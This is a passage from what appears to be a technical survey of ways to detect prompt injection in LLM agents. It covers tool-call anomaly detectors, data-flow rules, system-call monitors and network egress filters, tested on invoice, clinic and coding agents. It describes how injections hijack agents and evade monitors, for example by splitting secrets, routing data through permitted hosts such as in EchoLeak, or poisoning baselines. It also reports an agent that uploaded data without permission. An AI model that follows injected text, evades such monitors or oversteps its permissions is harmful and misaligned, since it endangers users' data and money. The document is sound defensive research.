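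Kale and Vishwanath tested how much this matters with a classifier that has no access to the model. It uses seven numbers, four about the position in the conversation and three about text lengths. On AgentDojo, it reached an area under the curve of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the real probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

A further test compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. It also included look-alikes, which put a harmless notice in the same formatting as the attack. Across six open models, the standard probe's median area under the curve against clean twins was 0.87 for applications that had appeared in training, so the probe was detecting part of the injection. But at its default threshold, it flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins, 98% of the look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a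 laptop to a workshop.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem in an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. The probe separated 20 injected steps from about 200 clean ones with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.998. When the same injections were compared with a control that the paper calls C-scrambled, the AUC was 0.489, no better than chance, and the control had a slightly higher average score than the injections. Kale and Vishwanath note that a baseline that used only metadata scored 1.000 on this agent.

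Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as negative examples and used a slightly different linear classifier. In familiar applications, the new probe flagged 17% of clean twins and 11% of look-alikes. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal outputs in training, it caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of this improvement in detection came from the new classifier, which caught 91% when trained on the old data. The new data mainly reduced false alarms. In a layered system at the default threshold, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, and the new probe would send 74,000.

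The improvement carried over only partly to new applications. False alarms remained low, but at the default threshold the new probe flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

Matched examples also help filters that read only text. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple word-frequency classifier on the same data, and its false alarms on look-alikes in familiar applications fell from 81% to 4%. In new applications, the share of attacks it caught depended on the threshold. With the threshold from the training applications, it caught 38% of the successful attacks, while the probe caught 82%. With a threshold set on the new application's harmless traffic, it caught 87%, while the probe caught 74%. A company that can collect a sample of its normal tool outputs may therefore do as well with a text filter as with a probe, at least against AgentDojo's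 fixed attacks.

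## Finding anomalies in the agent's tool calls

An input filter checks a bill before the agent acts on it, but a detector can also check what the agent does afterward. If a bill contains an injected line and the invoice agent still pays only the supplier, the attack has failed. If the agent pays a stranger, the payment appears in the tool-call log, even when the line was worded mildly enough to get past every filter.

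### The shape of a hijacked run

An injected line cannot affect anything the agent did before reading it. A successful attack therefore begins with harmless steps, followed by a poisoned tool output and then one or more actions that serve the attacker. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, a collection of simulated runs, give every step one of four labels:

- B (benign): the step serves the user's task.
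- I (injection point): the tool output contains an injection that the agent goes on to obey.
- H (hijacked): the agent's action serves the attacker.
- F (failed injection): the tool output contains an injection that the agent refuses.

Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent to pay a supplier's latest bill, which contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the money to a different account.

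| Step | Tool call | Tool output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the supplier | The supplier's account number | B |
| 2 | Search the inbox for the latest bill | One matching message | B |
| 3 | Open the bill | The charges and the injected line | I |
| 4 | Pay the stranger's account | Payment confirmed | H |

None of these calls is unusual by itself. The evidence comes from comparing step 4 with the rest of the run. The supplier lookup returned a different account, and the stranger's account first appears in the bill.

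Agents don't always obey an injection immediately or completely. Pinjari and Saint-Germain distinguish three patterns of successful attack and one of failed attack. In the table, B<sup>+</sup> means one or more benign steps in a row.

| Pattern | Labels | What the invoice agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | B<sup>+</sup> I H<sup>+</sup> | Pay the stranger, as above |
| Partial hijack | B<sup>+</sup> I, one or two H, B<sup>+</sup> | Pay the stranger, notice the mistake, then pay the supplier |
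| Delayed execution | B<sup>+</sup> I B<sup>+</sup> H B<sup>+</sup> | Enter the bill in the accounts, pay the stranger, then report to the clerk |
| Resisted attack | B<sup>+</sup> F B<sup>+</sup> | Reject the line and pay only the supplier |

A run counts as compromised only if it contains an H step, so an alarm on an attack that the agent resisted is a false positive, even though the company might want to know about the attempt.

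To recognise an H step, a detector has to compare it with the agent's past runs, rules about where data may go, or labelled examples of attacks.

### Rules learned from normal runs

TraceAegis (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compares each run with rules learned from the same agent's normal runs. It reads the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls from a gateway between the agent and its tools. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which a company that rents an agent may be unable to see.

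TraceAegis first learns the order of calls. It assigns each tool a level based on which calls lead to which, and treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. It then splits each run into short chains. One test agent, for example, reads a patient's symptoms, looks up the right departments and fetches a checklist from each. With 18 departments, there are 306 ordered pairs of departments the agent could visit, but only 18 chains that each lead to a single department. The detector can therefore learn normal behaviour without seeing every combination.

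Next, a language model summarises the conditions under which each chain occurs. If patients with knee pain and arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the rule lists both symptoms as reasons to go there. A new run *P* is normal only if it passes a structural check and a semantic check:

Normal(*P*) = Struc(*P*) ∧ Sem(*P*)

The structural check tests whether each chain has occurred before, and the semantic check tests whether its conditions hold. In the hijacked invoice run, the order of calls is normal, so only the semantic check could catch the attack, and it would if the language model had identified that the payee's account always matches the supplier lookup.

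Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on one that files purchase requests. For each, they created 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and half had a familiar sequence that did not fit the case. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (another name for the true-positive rate):

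F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.965 on the clinic agent and 0.932 on the purchasing agent. The same model without the learned rules scored 0.850 and 0.842. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis reached only 0.814 and 0.739. When TraceAegis did not split runs into chains, its score with DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic agent fell to 0.756, because the rules mixed up conditions for different departments.

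The published scores are consistent with a test on equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs. In such a test, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 would have wrongly flagged about 3% of normal clinic runs and 7% of normal purchasing runs. An accounts department that pays hundreds of bills a day would struggle to handle false alarms at the 7% rate.

TraceAegis also reports a test on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. In one attack, hidden text in a public repository's configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. The system caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences (94.3%), but the paper gives no false-positive rate for the company's normal work.

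### Rules on where data may flow

A rule can also depend on where data comes from instead of what the agent usually does. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), developed at ByteDance, treats an agent's run as a computer program and traces what each tool call depends on.

Before each call, AgentArmor adds the new step to a graph of prompts, tool outputs, tool names and arguments. The graph also includes files and other data that the tools access but don't include in their output. A language model reads the run so far and infers which earlier texts led the agent to choose the tool and which supplied each argument. In the hijacked invoice run, the model should trace the payee's account to the bill.

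AgentArmor then gives each item a level of confidentiality and a level of integrity, which is how far the company trusts it. The levels are low, middle and high. For known tools and data, they come from a registry. An item with several sources takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. If data flows from *a* to *b*, the system requires

conf(*a*) ≤ conf(*b*) and integ(*a*) ≥ integ(*b*)

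The left-hand condition stops secrets from leaking, and the right-hand one stops untrusted text from controlling something important. If the payee's account number requires high integrity, a value from an outsider's bill fails the check, and AgentArmor ends the run before the bank receives the call. An account number from the supplier file passes. The amount is harder to check because it legitimately comes from the bill. The company would have to accept an untrusted amount or add a rule, such as requiring it to match the purchase order.

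On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model, AgentArmor reduced the share of successful attacks from 28% to 4%. It stopped 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded and 2% of the harmless cases. With GPT-4o-mini, those rates were 85% and 8%. Without an attack, the GPT-4o agent completed 72% of its tasks with AgentArmor and 73% without it. AgentArmor ends the whole run when a check fails, so an injection can still prevent the agent from finishing its task. Under attack, the agent completed 48% of its tasks.

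Most of the remaining failures occurred when the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a file. In one example, the user asked the agent to do exactly what a landlord's notice said, and the notice contained the injection. Wang and colleagues offer a stricter setting that never accepts such instructions, which catches more attacks but also stops legitimate tasks.

AgentArmor works without a baseline of normal runs, but it needs a description of every tool and a language model that traces dependencies correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can make mistakes and that attackers might exploit them. In their timing test, AgentArmor took about 21 seconds to run, mostly to build the dependency graph. It also relies on tools to report their output accurately, so it would miss a compromised PDF reader that changes an account number. Detecting that change may require records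 made outside the agent.

### DriftNet and its two outputs

A detector can also learn to recognise hijacked runs from labelled examples. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small model on their AgentDrift collection of 12,536 runs by agents that handle email, banking, web browsing, code and medical records. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the runs and their labels, following separate instructions for each pattern. Besides ordinary runs and attacks, the collection includes 1,500 harmless runs that look suspicious, such as those where the agent has to pay a genuine invoice or respond to a real request to change a password.

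DriftNet takes the finished log of a run and a list of the user's contacts. For each step, it joins the tool, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the tool output into one string. An existing sentence encoder turns this string into 768 numbers. DriftNet then adds four numbers that compare the arguments with the contact list. They record whether the arguments contain an email address, whether any of those addresses is external, a graded value for external addresses, and whether the arguments contain an external web address.

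An email address *m* is external if

*m* ∉ *E* and domain(*m*) ∉ *D*

where *E* is the set of addresses belonging to the user and the contacts, and *D* is the set of their domains. These features describe the agent's actions, not the text it read. In one banking run, the agent looks up loan fees and receives a fake policy that tells it to send sensitive information to an outside "security audit" address. All four features are 0 at this step because the agent's own request was clean. In the next step, the agent adds the outside address as a payee, and the features become 1, 1, 0.33 and 0.

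This contact check would not be enough for the invoice agent, because the features cover email and web addresses but not bank accounts. A payment to a stranger's account would leave all four features at 0, so the company would need an equivalent check against its supplier file. An attacker who had taken over a real supplier's mailbox would also pass as a known contact.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, processes the 772 numbers for all the steps together, so the representation of each step can draw on every other step, both earlier and later. One part of DriftNet then averages the step representations and estimates the probability that the run is compromised, while another assigns each step the most probable of the four labels. Training minimises the sum of the errors on both outputs, with extra weight on F steps because they make up only 2.1% of the data.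 The trained part of the model has about 1.8 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has.

The step labels tell an investigator which document to distrust and which actions to undo. Pinjari and Saint-Germain measure their accuracy in two ways. If *I* is the true set of injection points in a run and *Î* the predicted set, exact match is

EM = 1 if *Î* = *I*, and 0 otherwise

For the hijacked steps, they divide the number of steps in both the true set *H* and the predicted set *Ĥ* by the number in either:

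IoU = |*Ĥ* ∩ *H*| / |*Ĥ* ∪ *H*|

If steps 4 and 5 are hijacked and the detector marks steps 4, 5 and 6, the overlap is 2/3. Overlap and exact match are both averaged over attacked runs. A detector gets no credit under exact match if it is off by one step, which matters because the step next to the one with the poisoned document may involve a harmless document.

### DriftNet's results

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested the final model once, on 1,722 runs whose task templates were not in the training data. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on six features of the whole run, such as the number of steps, external recipients and suspicious keywords.

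| Pattern | Attacked runs | Caught by simple classifier | Caught by DriftNet | Exact entry point | Overlap of hijacked steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.998 |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.964 |
| Delayed execution | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 0.936 |
| All | 775 | 57.9% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 0.979 |

DriftNet's F1 was 0.983. It flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks, 1.5% of ordinary harmless runs and 2.9% of the harmless runs that looked suspicious. The simple classifier flagged 17% of the resisted attacks, probably because the injected text was still in the log and contained suspicious words. The classifier also did poorly on partial hijacks and delayed executions, which shows that one or two bad steps barely change a summary of the whole run.

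DriftNet missed 12 attacks, eight of them delayed executions. It gave 11 of the 12 a probability below 0.12, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught them. In 11 of the 12 misses, the hijacked action, such as freezing a card or moving an email, stayed inside the user's own systems, and the contact features showed nothing. But in nine of the 12, the supposed injection point contained no readable instruction, so some of these misses may be errors in the dataset.

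### What DriftNet may have learned from its data

One model wrote all the runs, so Pinjari and Saint-Germain caution that their results do not establish how DriftNet would perform on real agents or even on runs written by another model. The runs are also short (3 to 11 steps), and none of the attacks were designed to evade DriftNet.

They also found that the fictional users in the runs could inflate the scores. Each run has one user, with a company and contacts. The programs that generated the runs often started at the same time and created separate sets of users, so in four of the five domains, most users appear in only one kind of run. A lookup that ignores the agent's behaviour and predicts each user's usual label was right 86.1% of the time on the collection's standard split and 86.9% on the split used for DriftNet, where always guessing the more common label would be right 55.0% of the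 time. DriftNet's sentence encoder reads the names and companies, although its contact features do not identify the user.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that a user's identity cannot reveal which step contains the injection, and that the lookup is not accurate enough to explain the low false-positive rates. The email results support this. Every kind of email run used the same set of users, so names should help little there, yet DriftNet caught 98.7% of the email attacks and flagged only 0.5% of the other email runs.

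The agent's stated reasoning may be a bigger problem. The instructions for generating a resisted attack required the agent to explain its refusal, which it did in an average of 54 words. After a partial hijack, it had to name what had gone wrong. These explanations are part of DriftNet's input, so its perfect result on resisted attacks may come partly from recognising written refusals. A real agent may ignore an injected line without comment, and some providers hide their models' reasoning. Testing DriftNet without the stated reasoning would show how much it can learn from the tool calls alone.

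### Workflows of several agents

An agent may delegate parts of a task to other agents. For example, one might read bills, another check suppliers and a third make payments. An injection that one agent reads can then lead another to make harmful tool calls. *SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by representing the whole workflow as a graph. Its nodes are plans, tool calls, messages and system events such as retries, and its edges show their order, delegation and the flow of data.

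Skynet trains only on normal workflows. For each one, it creates harmless variants, for example by reordering independent steps, and variants with a single small violation, such as data from an unexpected source. Two neural networks, one for the content of the steps and one for the structure of the graph, learn to place the harmless variants near the original and the others further away. Skynet then groups the normal workflows into 150 clusters with centres *c<sub>k</sub>*. A new workflow *G*, with position *z*(*G*), gets the score

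*S*(*G*) = min<sub>*k*</sub> ‖*z*(*G*) − *c<sub>k</sub>*‖²

A high score means the workflow is far from every known kind of normal behaviour. The threshold was set so that fewer than 1% of normal workflows should exceed it. With a single cluster instead of many, recall on the combined tests fell from 94.8% to 65.6%.

Skynet flagged about 5 of 562 harmless test runs (0.89%). It caught all 111 runs from one safety benchmark and all 200 from a benchmark of ordinary agent errors. On ATBench, a broader collection, it caught 82.7% of 497 abnormal runs but only 74.0% of those with an indirect prompt injection. In the same comparison, TraceAegis caught 96.4% of the runs from the safety benchmark but only 34.6% of those from ATBench, so its success on fixed procedures did not extend to more varied tasks.

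These results probably overstate Skynet's ability to recognise attacks. The harmless runs came from a different dataset than the abnormal ones, so Skynet may have learned to tell the datasets apart. ATBench also contains runs labelled safe, and the share of them that Skynet flags would help show whether this happened. Even if the scores are accurate, an alarm would not show that an outsider was involved, since Skynet also flags an agent that has simply planned badly.

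### How baselines go out of date

A detector that learns from normal runs needs enough of them. If a legitimate path occurs in a share *p* of runs, the probability that it never appears in *n* recorded runs is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A path that the agent takes once in a thousand runs has a 27% chance of being absent from 1,300 recorded runs. In that case, the path's first appearance would cause a false alarm. TraceAegis reduces this problem by learning short chains instead of whole runs, and Skynet by creating harmless variants. Neither method can cover a kind of task that the company has never recorded.

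If the company lets its invoice agent issue refunds, every refund will look abnormal at first. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a monitor for agents that compares prompts with stored examples, lets users label its alarms. It adds prompts that caused false alarms to its examples of normal use, and prompts that caused real ones to its examples of what to flag. Before accepting the changes, it repeats its evaluation with both the old and the new examples. A clerk who mistook an attack for a false alarm could still cause the monitor to accept the next attack.

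A new version of the agent's model can change its behaviour even when the tasks stay the same. *RADE* (2026), a framework for operating language-model systems, measures the change between versions *t* and *t* + 1 as

*D* = P(*g<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>*t*+1</sub>(*x*))

where *g<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is the type of outcome for request *x*, such as answering, refusing, asking a person or authorising an action. The company estimates *D* on a fixed set of test requests and adds fresh ones to cover new conditions. If the new version pays a test bill but sends the money to the wrong account, the outcome type is still "authorise", so the company also has to check the details. And because agents vary between identical runs, *D* can be above zero even without an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends running each test several times and recording the results with the model and prompt versions.

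*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure. When the provider releases a new model version, the company suspends the agent, discards the old baseline and builds a new one before putting the agent back into use. This avoids comparing the new model with the old model's behavior, but the company can't use the agent in the meantime.

The recorded runs may also already contain attacks. If a thief was diverting payments while the company collected its baseline, the detector could learn to treat the thief's account as a normal payee. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which poisoned training data shifted what a detector learned as normal. That work did not involve agents, but *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes how an attacker without access to the training system can corrupt an agent's training data by poisoning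 the environment where developers collect runs. The same approach could presumably contaminate a detector's baseline.

TraceAegis would be slow to recover from this, because new runs can add to its learned relations between tools but cannot remove any. The company would have to rebuild the baseline from clean runs, which it can get by giving the agent known requests and controlled tool outputs, much as Liu and colleagues did for their tests. But controlled runs are likely to leave out some unusual, legitimate cases that occur in real work, so they are likely to cause more false alarms. Continuously updating the baseline from live runs would cover those cases but could let an attacker change it slowly over many sessions.

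### Alarms that come after the payment

DriftNet reads a finished log, so it cannot block an action. By the time it labels step 4 of the invoice run as hijacked, the bank has sent the money. The label can still help the company recall the payment and find other runs that used the same bill. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest scoring the log while it grows, but they have not tested this. DriftNet would then have less information about each step, because it could not use later steps to interpret earlier ones.

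Skynet can update its score after each step, with an average delay of 5 to 105 milliseconds at the points measured. This may stop a long attack partway through, but a payment made in a single step has already gone through by the time Skynet scores it. To prevent a malicious payment, the harness has to hold the call until a check is finished, as it does with AgentArmor. MELON and AttriGuard, which re-run the agent under altered conditions, also examine calls before they take effect. Such checks delay harmless calls too, so a company might reserve them for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, and leave the rest to a detector that reads the log afterwards.

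## Watching system calls and network traffic

TraceAegis, AgentArmor and DriftNet all work from a record of the agent's tool calls, which shows little of what happens inside a tool. If the invoice agent runs a script that converts a PDF to text, its log contains the command and whatever the script prints, but doesn't list the files the script opened or the servers it contacted. A company has to monitor the operating system and the network to see those.

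### What the agent's log leaves out

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) illustrates the gap with an agent that checks a bibliography for invented references. One step in its trajectory is code that looks up seven titles in Crossref, a database of academic publications. The system-call record shows 35 connections to Crossref during that step.

In a malicious version of the task, an altered skill contained an instruction to run a script before reporting results. The script uploaded the user's private login keys to an outside server, then ran the checks the task required. The trajectory contained one command that finished successfully, while the system-call record showed a program opening a key file and then connecting to that server.

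More detailed logging would help only up to a point, because the agent's own software writes the log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four control file access at the same privilege level at which they process input. An attacker who took over an agent's process could probably alter its log too.

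### What the operating system records

A program makes a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or contacts a server. A monitor in the kernel can therefore record these events without the program's cooperation. On Linux, many monitors use eBPF, a mechanism that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The kernel checks each of these programs before loading it, for instance to make sure it accesses memory safely.

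A monitor can work out which events belong to an agent by starting with the agent's process and following every process it creates, directly or indirectly. This works for scripts the agent writes and runs within a single step. It fails when data passes through a file to an unrelated program. Suppose the invoice agent runs a script that copies the supplier list into a shared folder, and the company's backup program uploads the folder an hour later. The agent did not start the backup program, so the upload looks unrelated to the agent.

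Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, handle this case by marking both processes and files. Let *m*(*x*) be 1 if the process or file *x* carries the agent's mark and 0 otherwise. Whenever an event passes influence from *x* to *y*, the monitor updates

*m*(*y*) ← *m*(*y*) ∨ *m*(*x*)

A new process inherits its parent's mark. A file gets the mark of any process that writes to it, and a process gets the mark of any file it reads. When a marked process ends, its parent also receives the mark. In the example, the mark would pass from the script to the copied file and then to the backup program.

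Cui and colleagues tested this with a script that wrote and renamed a file, which an independent program then read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two versions of the monitor and two types of processor. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent application reports about itself, did not trace the chain past the file. In a stress test, Agent-Warden increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

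The test shows that the marks travel as intended, but it doesn't show whether they can identify attacks. Marks spread easily, because a parent process gets a mark from its child even if it never uses the child's output. The prototype doesn't follow data through network connections or some faster ways of accessing files, and it can lose a file's mark when the computer restarts or runs short of memory.

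### How AgentSpy checks a run

AgentSpy uses fixed rules to turn system records into alarms. It runs the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system, and starts every run from the same state. It installs the task's software before recording starts, so the installation doesn't appear in the record. Falco, an open-source security monitor based on eBPF, then watches the system calls of the agent and every program it starts.

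The rules prohibit four kinds of behaviour:

- reading credentials and secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace
- running programs from untrusted locations or gaining extra privileges
- contacting hosts that are not on the task's list of permitted ones

Each rule applies to a single system call. An alert includes the rule, the call, the process that made it, and details such as the process's command line and working directory. An investigator can see, for example, that an upload program opened a private key and which command started the program. The same record always produces the same alerts because no language model interprets it.

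The variation between an agent's runs also appears at this level, which makes baselines of system calls like those of Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji harder to use. Bühler and colleagues compared the commands, files and hosts in repeated runs of 77 tasks. For each type of resource, they calculated the share *p*(*r*) of the run's activity that involved resource *r*, and measured the similarity of runs *a* and *b* as

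sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ min(*p<sub>a</sub>*(*r*), *p<sub>b</sub>*(*r*)) / Σ max(*p<sub>a</sub>*(*r*), *p<sub>b</sub>*(*r*))

A score of 1 means the proportions are identical. With GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated runs of the same task averaged 0.60 over the three types, compared with 0.30 when the set included runs of a very different task. This difference is large enough to tell tasks apart, but one stolen file would barely change the score of a run that opens dozens of others, whereas a single matching call would trigger a rule against reading private keys.

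AgentSpy audits a skill before a company uses it, so it lets an attack run to completion inside the microVM. The same kind of rule can stop an attack on a live system. For example, Tetragon, another eBPF monitor, can terminate a process that tries to open a credential file it doesn't need (*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, 2026).

### AgentSpy's test on malicious skills

Bühler and colleagues took five attacks from Skill-Inject, a benchmark of skills with malicious instructions. The attacks were data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. Each skill told the agent to run a malicious script, so the trajectory would show only the command that started it.

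Each task ran five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. In the control runs, any malicious script stayed in the skill's folder. The agent used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older model that had proved easy to attack this way in earlier tests.

| Runs | Number | Runs with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Injected, and the agent carried out the attack | 18 | 14 |
| Injected, but the agent did not carry it out | 7 | 0 |
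| Control, without the malicious instruction | 25 | 0 |

AgentSpy caught every attack that the agent carried out in four of the five categories, and its overall true-positive rate was 78%. All four misses were in the backdoor category, where the script added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, a program that developers use to store and share code. The change stayed inside the agent's workspace, where the rules permit writing, and the agent never sent code to the new address during the run, so nothing crossed a boundary that AgentSpy monitors.

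The network rule should raise an alert if the agent later sent code to that address, but a company that audited the skill with one short run might have approved the skill by then. Bühler and colleagues suggest a custom rule that flags any new Git address in tasks that have no reason to add one. A company would have to anticipate other dormant changes in the same way.

The 32 runs without an attack produced no false alarms, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the runs had been independent, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 9% (1 − 0.05<sup>1/32</sup>, at 95% confidence). The runs also repeat only five tasks.

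AgentSpy's other experiment suggests that the network rule would raise more false alarms in broader use. No attacker was present, but in eight of the 88 combinations of task and model where all three runs passed the task's tests, the agent consulted an irrelevant online service. In the bibliography task, one agent turned to ordinary web searches when its Crossref lookups were inconclusive. Each such run would trigger an alert unless the permitted list included those search engines. Adding them would prevent these alerts but give an attacker more permitted hosts to misuse.

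### Connecting system events to the model's messages

A system-call record shows that a program opened a key file but not why. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the reason by recording the agent's exchanges with its language model alongside its system calls. These exchanges are encrypted on the network, so AgentSight reads them on the agent's own machine by attaching eBPF probes to the encryption library, where the text is still readable.

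AgentSight links a model's message to later system events in three ways. It follows the tree of processes that the agent starts, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the message, and checks whether file names, web addresses or commands in the message reappear in system calls. If the model outputs a command to run a script and the script opens a file containing a key, the process tree connects the message to the file access even though the key doesn't appear in the message.

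AgentSight then passes the combined record to a second language model, which checks it for signs of an attack. In one test, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden injection. The agent sent an outside server a system file listing the machine's user accounts. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal.

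A fixed rule would have needed to list that file or server in advance, whereas the second model could compare the upload with the task. But this was a single case study, and Zheng and colleagues report no detection rate or false-positive rate. Bühler and colleagues object that models used as judges can miss details and give different verdicts on the same record. Like the judges that screen text, AgentSight's second model is vulnerable to prompt injection, because the messages it reads can include the one that compromised the agent. It runs in the background, so its verdict may arrive after the data has been sent.

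Zheng and colleagues found that AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%, with a range of 0.4% to 4.9%. They ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without it. AgentSpy's timing tests showed no significant slowdown in ten runs per condition, but the standard deviation between runs of the same task was between 7% and 85% of the median. Both results suggest that the slowdown from monitoring is small compared with the normal variation in an agent's running time, but neither measures it precisely.

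### Requests that carry data out

Stolen data has to leave the system, so outgoing traffic (egress) is an obvious place to look for theft. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested how often an agent leaks data while its answer to the user looks harmless. They asked an agent to summarise a web page, and the harness automatically added the page's title, description and other text to the model's context. Some of this text contained instructions to send a secret from the context to an outside server.

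The researchers placed the injection in four different parts of the page, used direct links or redirects, and had the agent send the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. The agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of them (88.1%), and in 95% of the successful attacks its answer gave no sign of the leak.

The success rate was high because the conditions favoured the attacker. Lan and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, put the secret directly in its context, and gave it almost no safety instructions. The difference between the agent's answer and its network traffic is a more useful finding than the success rate, because an agent can write a good summary and make a harmful request in the same run.

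In 120 control runs on harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server. Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that outbound traffic is a very clean signal, but the result is not a false-positive rate for a real detector. A company normally doesn't know in advance which server is the attacker's, as they did, so its monitor has to judge every unfamiliar destination, including harmless ones.

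A monitor can also inspect what a request contains. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 97% of runs when the agent sent the secret whole, but in 26% when the agent split it. Splitting also made the attack less reliable, reducing the share of runs that sent anything to the attacker from about 99% to 77%.

One of the filters in the study looks for random-looking values, which are typical of passwords and access keys. It calculates the Shannon entropy of each value from the share *p<sub>i</sub>* of each character in it:

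*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*

The filter blocks values longer than 10 characters with an entropy above 4. A four-character piece is too short and can't have an entropy above 2, so a filter that checks each value separately will never flag it. To detect a secret split into such pieces, the monitor would have to combine several requests to the same destination. The study also didn't show how well the filter works on whole secrets, because the agent never tried to send one in the 30 runs with the filter on.

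A list of permitted domains gave more convincing results. The agent tried to reach the attacker's server in all 30 runs of that test, and the list blocked every attempt. But the server was clearly not on the list, and Lan and colleagues warn that an attacker could instead route the data through a legitimate site.

### EchoLeak and permitted hosts

The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711) shows how data can leave through a permitted host. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of Aim Labs, the security researchers who discovered the flaw. When an employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents and follow the email's instructions. Its answer then made the employee's browser send out confidential data.

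Microsoft had an input filter for such emails, but the researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if for the human recipient. Microsoft also restricted the domains from which Copilot's web page could load images, but a Microsoft Teams service on the permitted list contacted the outside server on the browser's behalf and sent the data out.

A company's network monitor would therefore have recorded a browser contacting Microsoft, which happens all day in an office that uses Microsoft 365. That record is about as likely without an attack as with one, so it barely helps detect one. The employee would also have had little to notice. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) compares the visible effect to a broken image or link.

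According to Reddy and Gujral, Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. EchoLeak therefore shows what an attack could do, but it is not an example of monitors missing an actual theft. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes a later flaw of this kind in the same product, which could let an outsider obtain information over a network.

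A network monitor can usually see the destination, timing and size of an encrypted request, but not its contents, which makes traffic to permitted hosts harder to monitor. The built-in network filter for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks the name of the requested host and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that permitting a broad domain such as github.com may allow data to leak, and that some attackers may evade the filter through domain fronting, which disguises a request's real destination as a permitted one. Docker, whose software isolates agents in a similar way, gives the same warning about broad domains. On GitHub, for example, a company's own code and a stranger's may share a hostname, so the hostname alone does not distinguish them.

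A company can inspect encrypted traffic by routing it through a proxy that decrypts it, or by reading the text on the agent's machine before encryption, as AgentSight does. Either method gives the monitor access to passwords and confidential documents, which makes the monitor a valuable target. The monitor also has to detect stolen data that an attacker has split up or encoded.

### Purpose and remote actions

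Even a complete system record can't show whether an action was what the user wanted. Bühler and colleagues describe a case OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which one of its agents uploaded data to a public site without permission, only to get a web address it could cite. The system calls for this upload could look much like those for a theft directed by an outsider. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what the agent had read and what the user had asked for.

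The record also covers only the machines that the company monitors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration of an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. A malicious email could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and send it to an attacker. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the monitoring software of the user's company might have recorded nothing.

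The same limit applies when an agent runs locally but acts through a remote service. When the invoice agent pays a bill, its machine opens an encrypted connection to the bank, whether the money goes to the supplier or to a thief. The system calls may be identical in both cases, though the agent's tool-call log and the bank's records should both contain the account number. If a thief uses the agent's stolen token from another computer, the thief's actions produce no system calls on the agent's machine.

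## Re-running the agent and planting decoys

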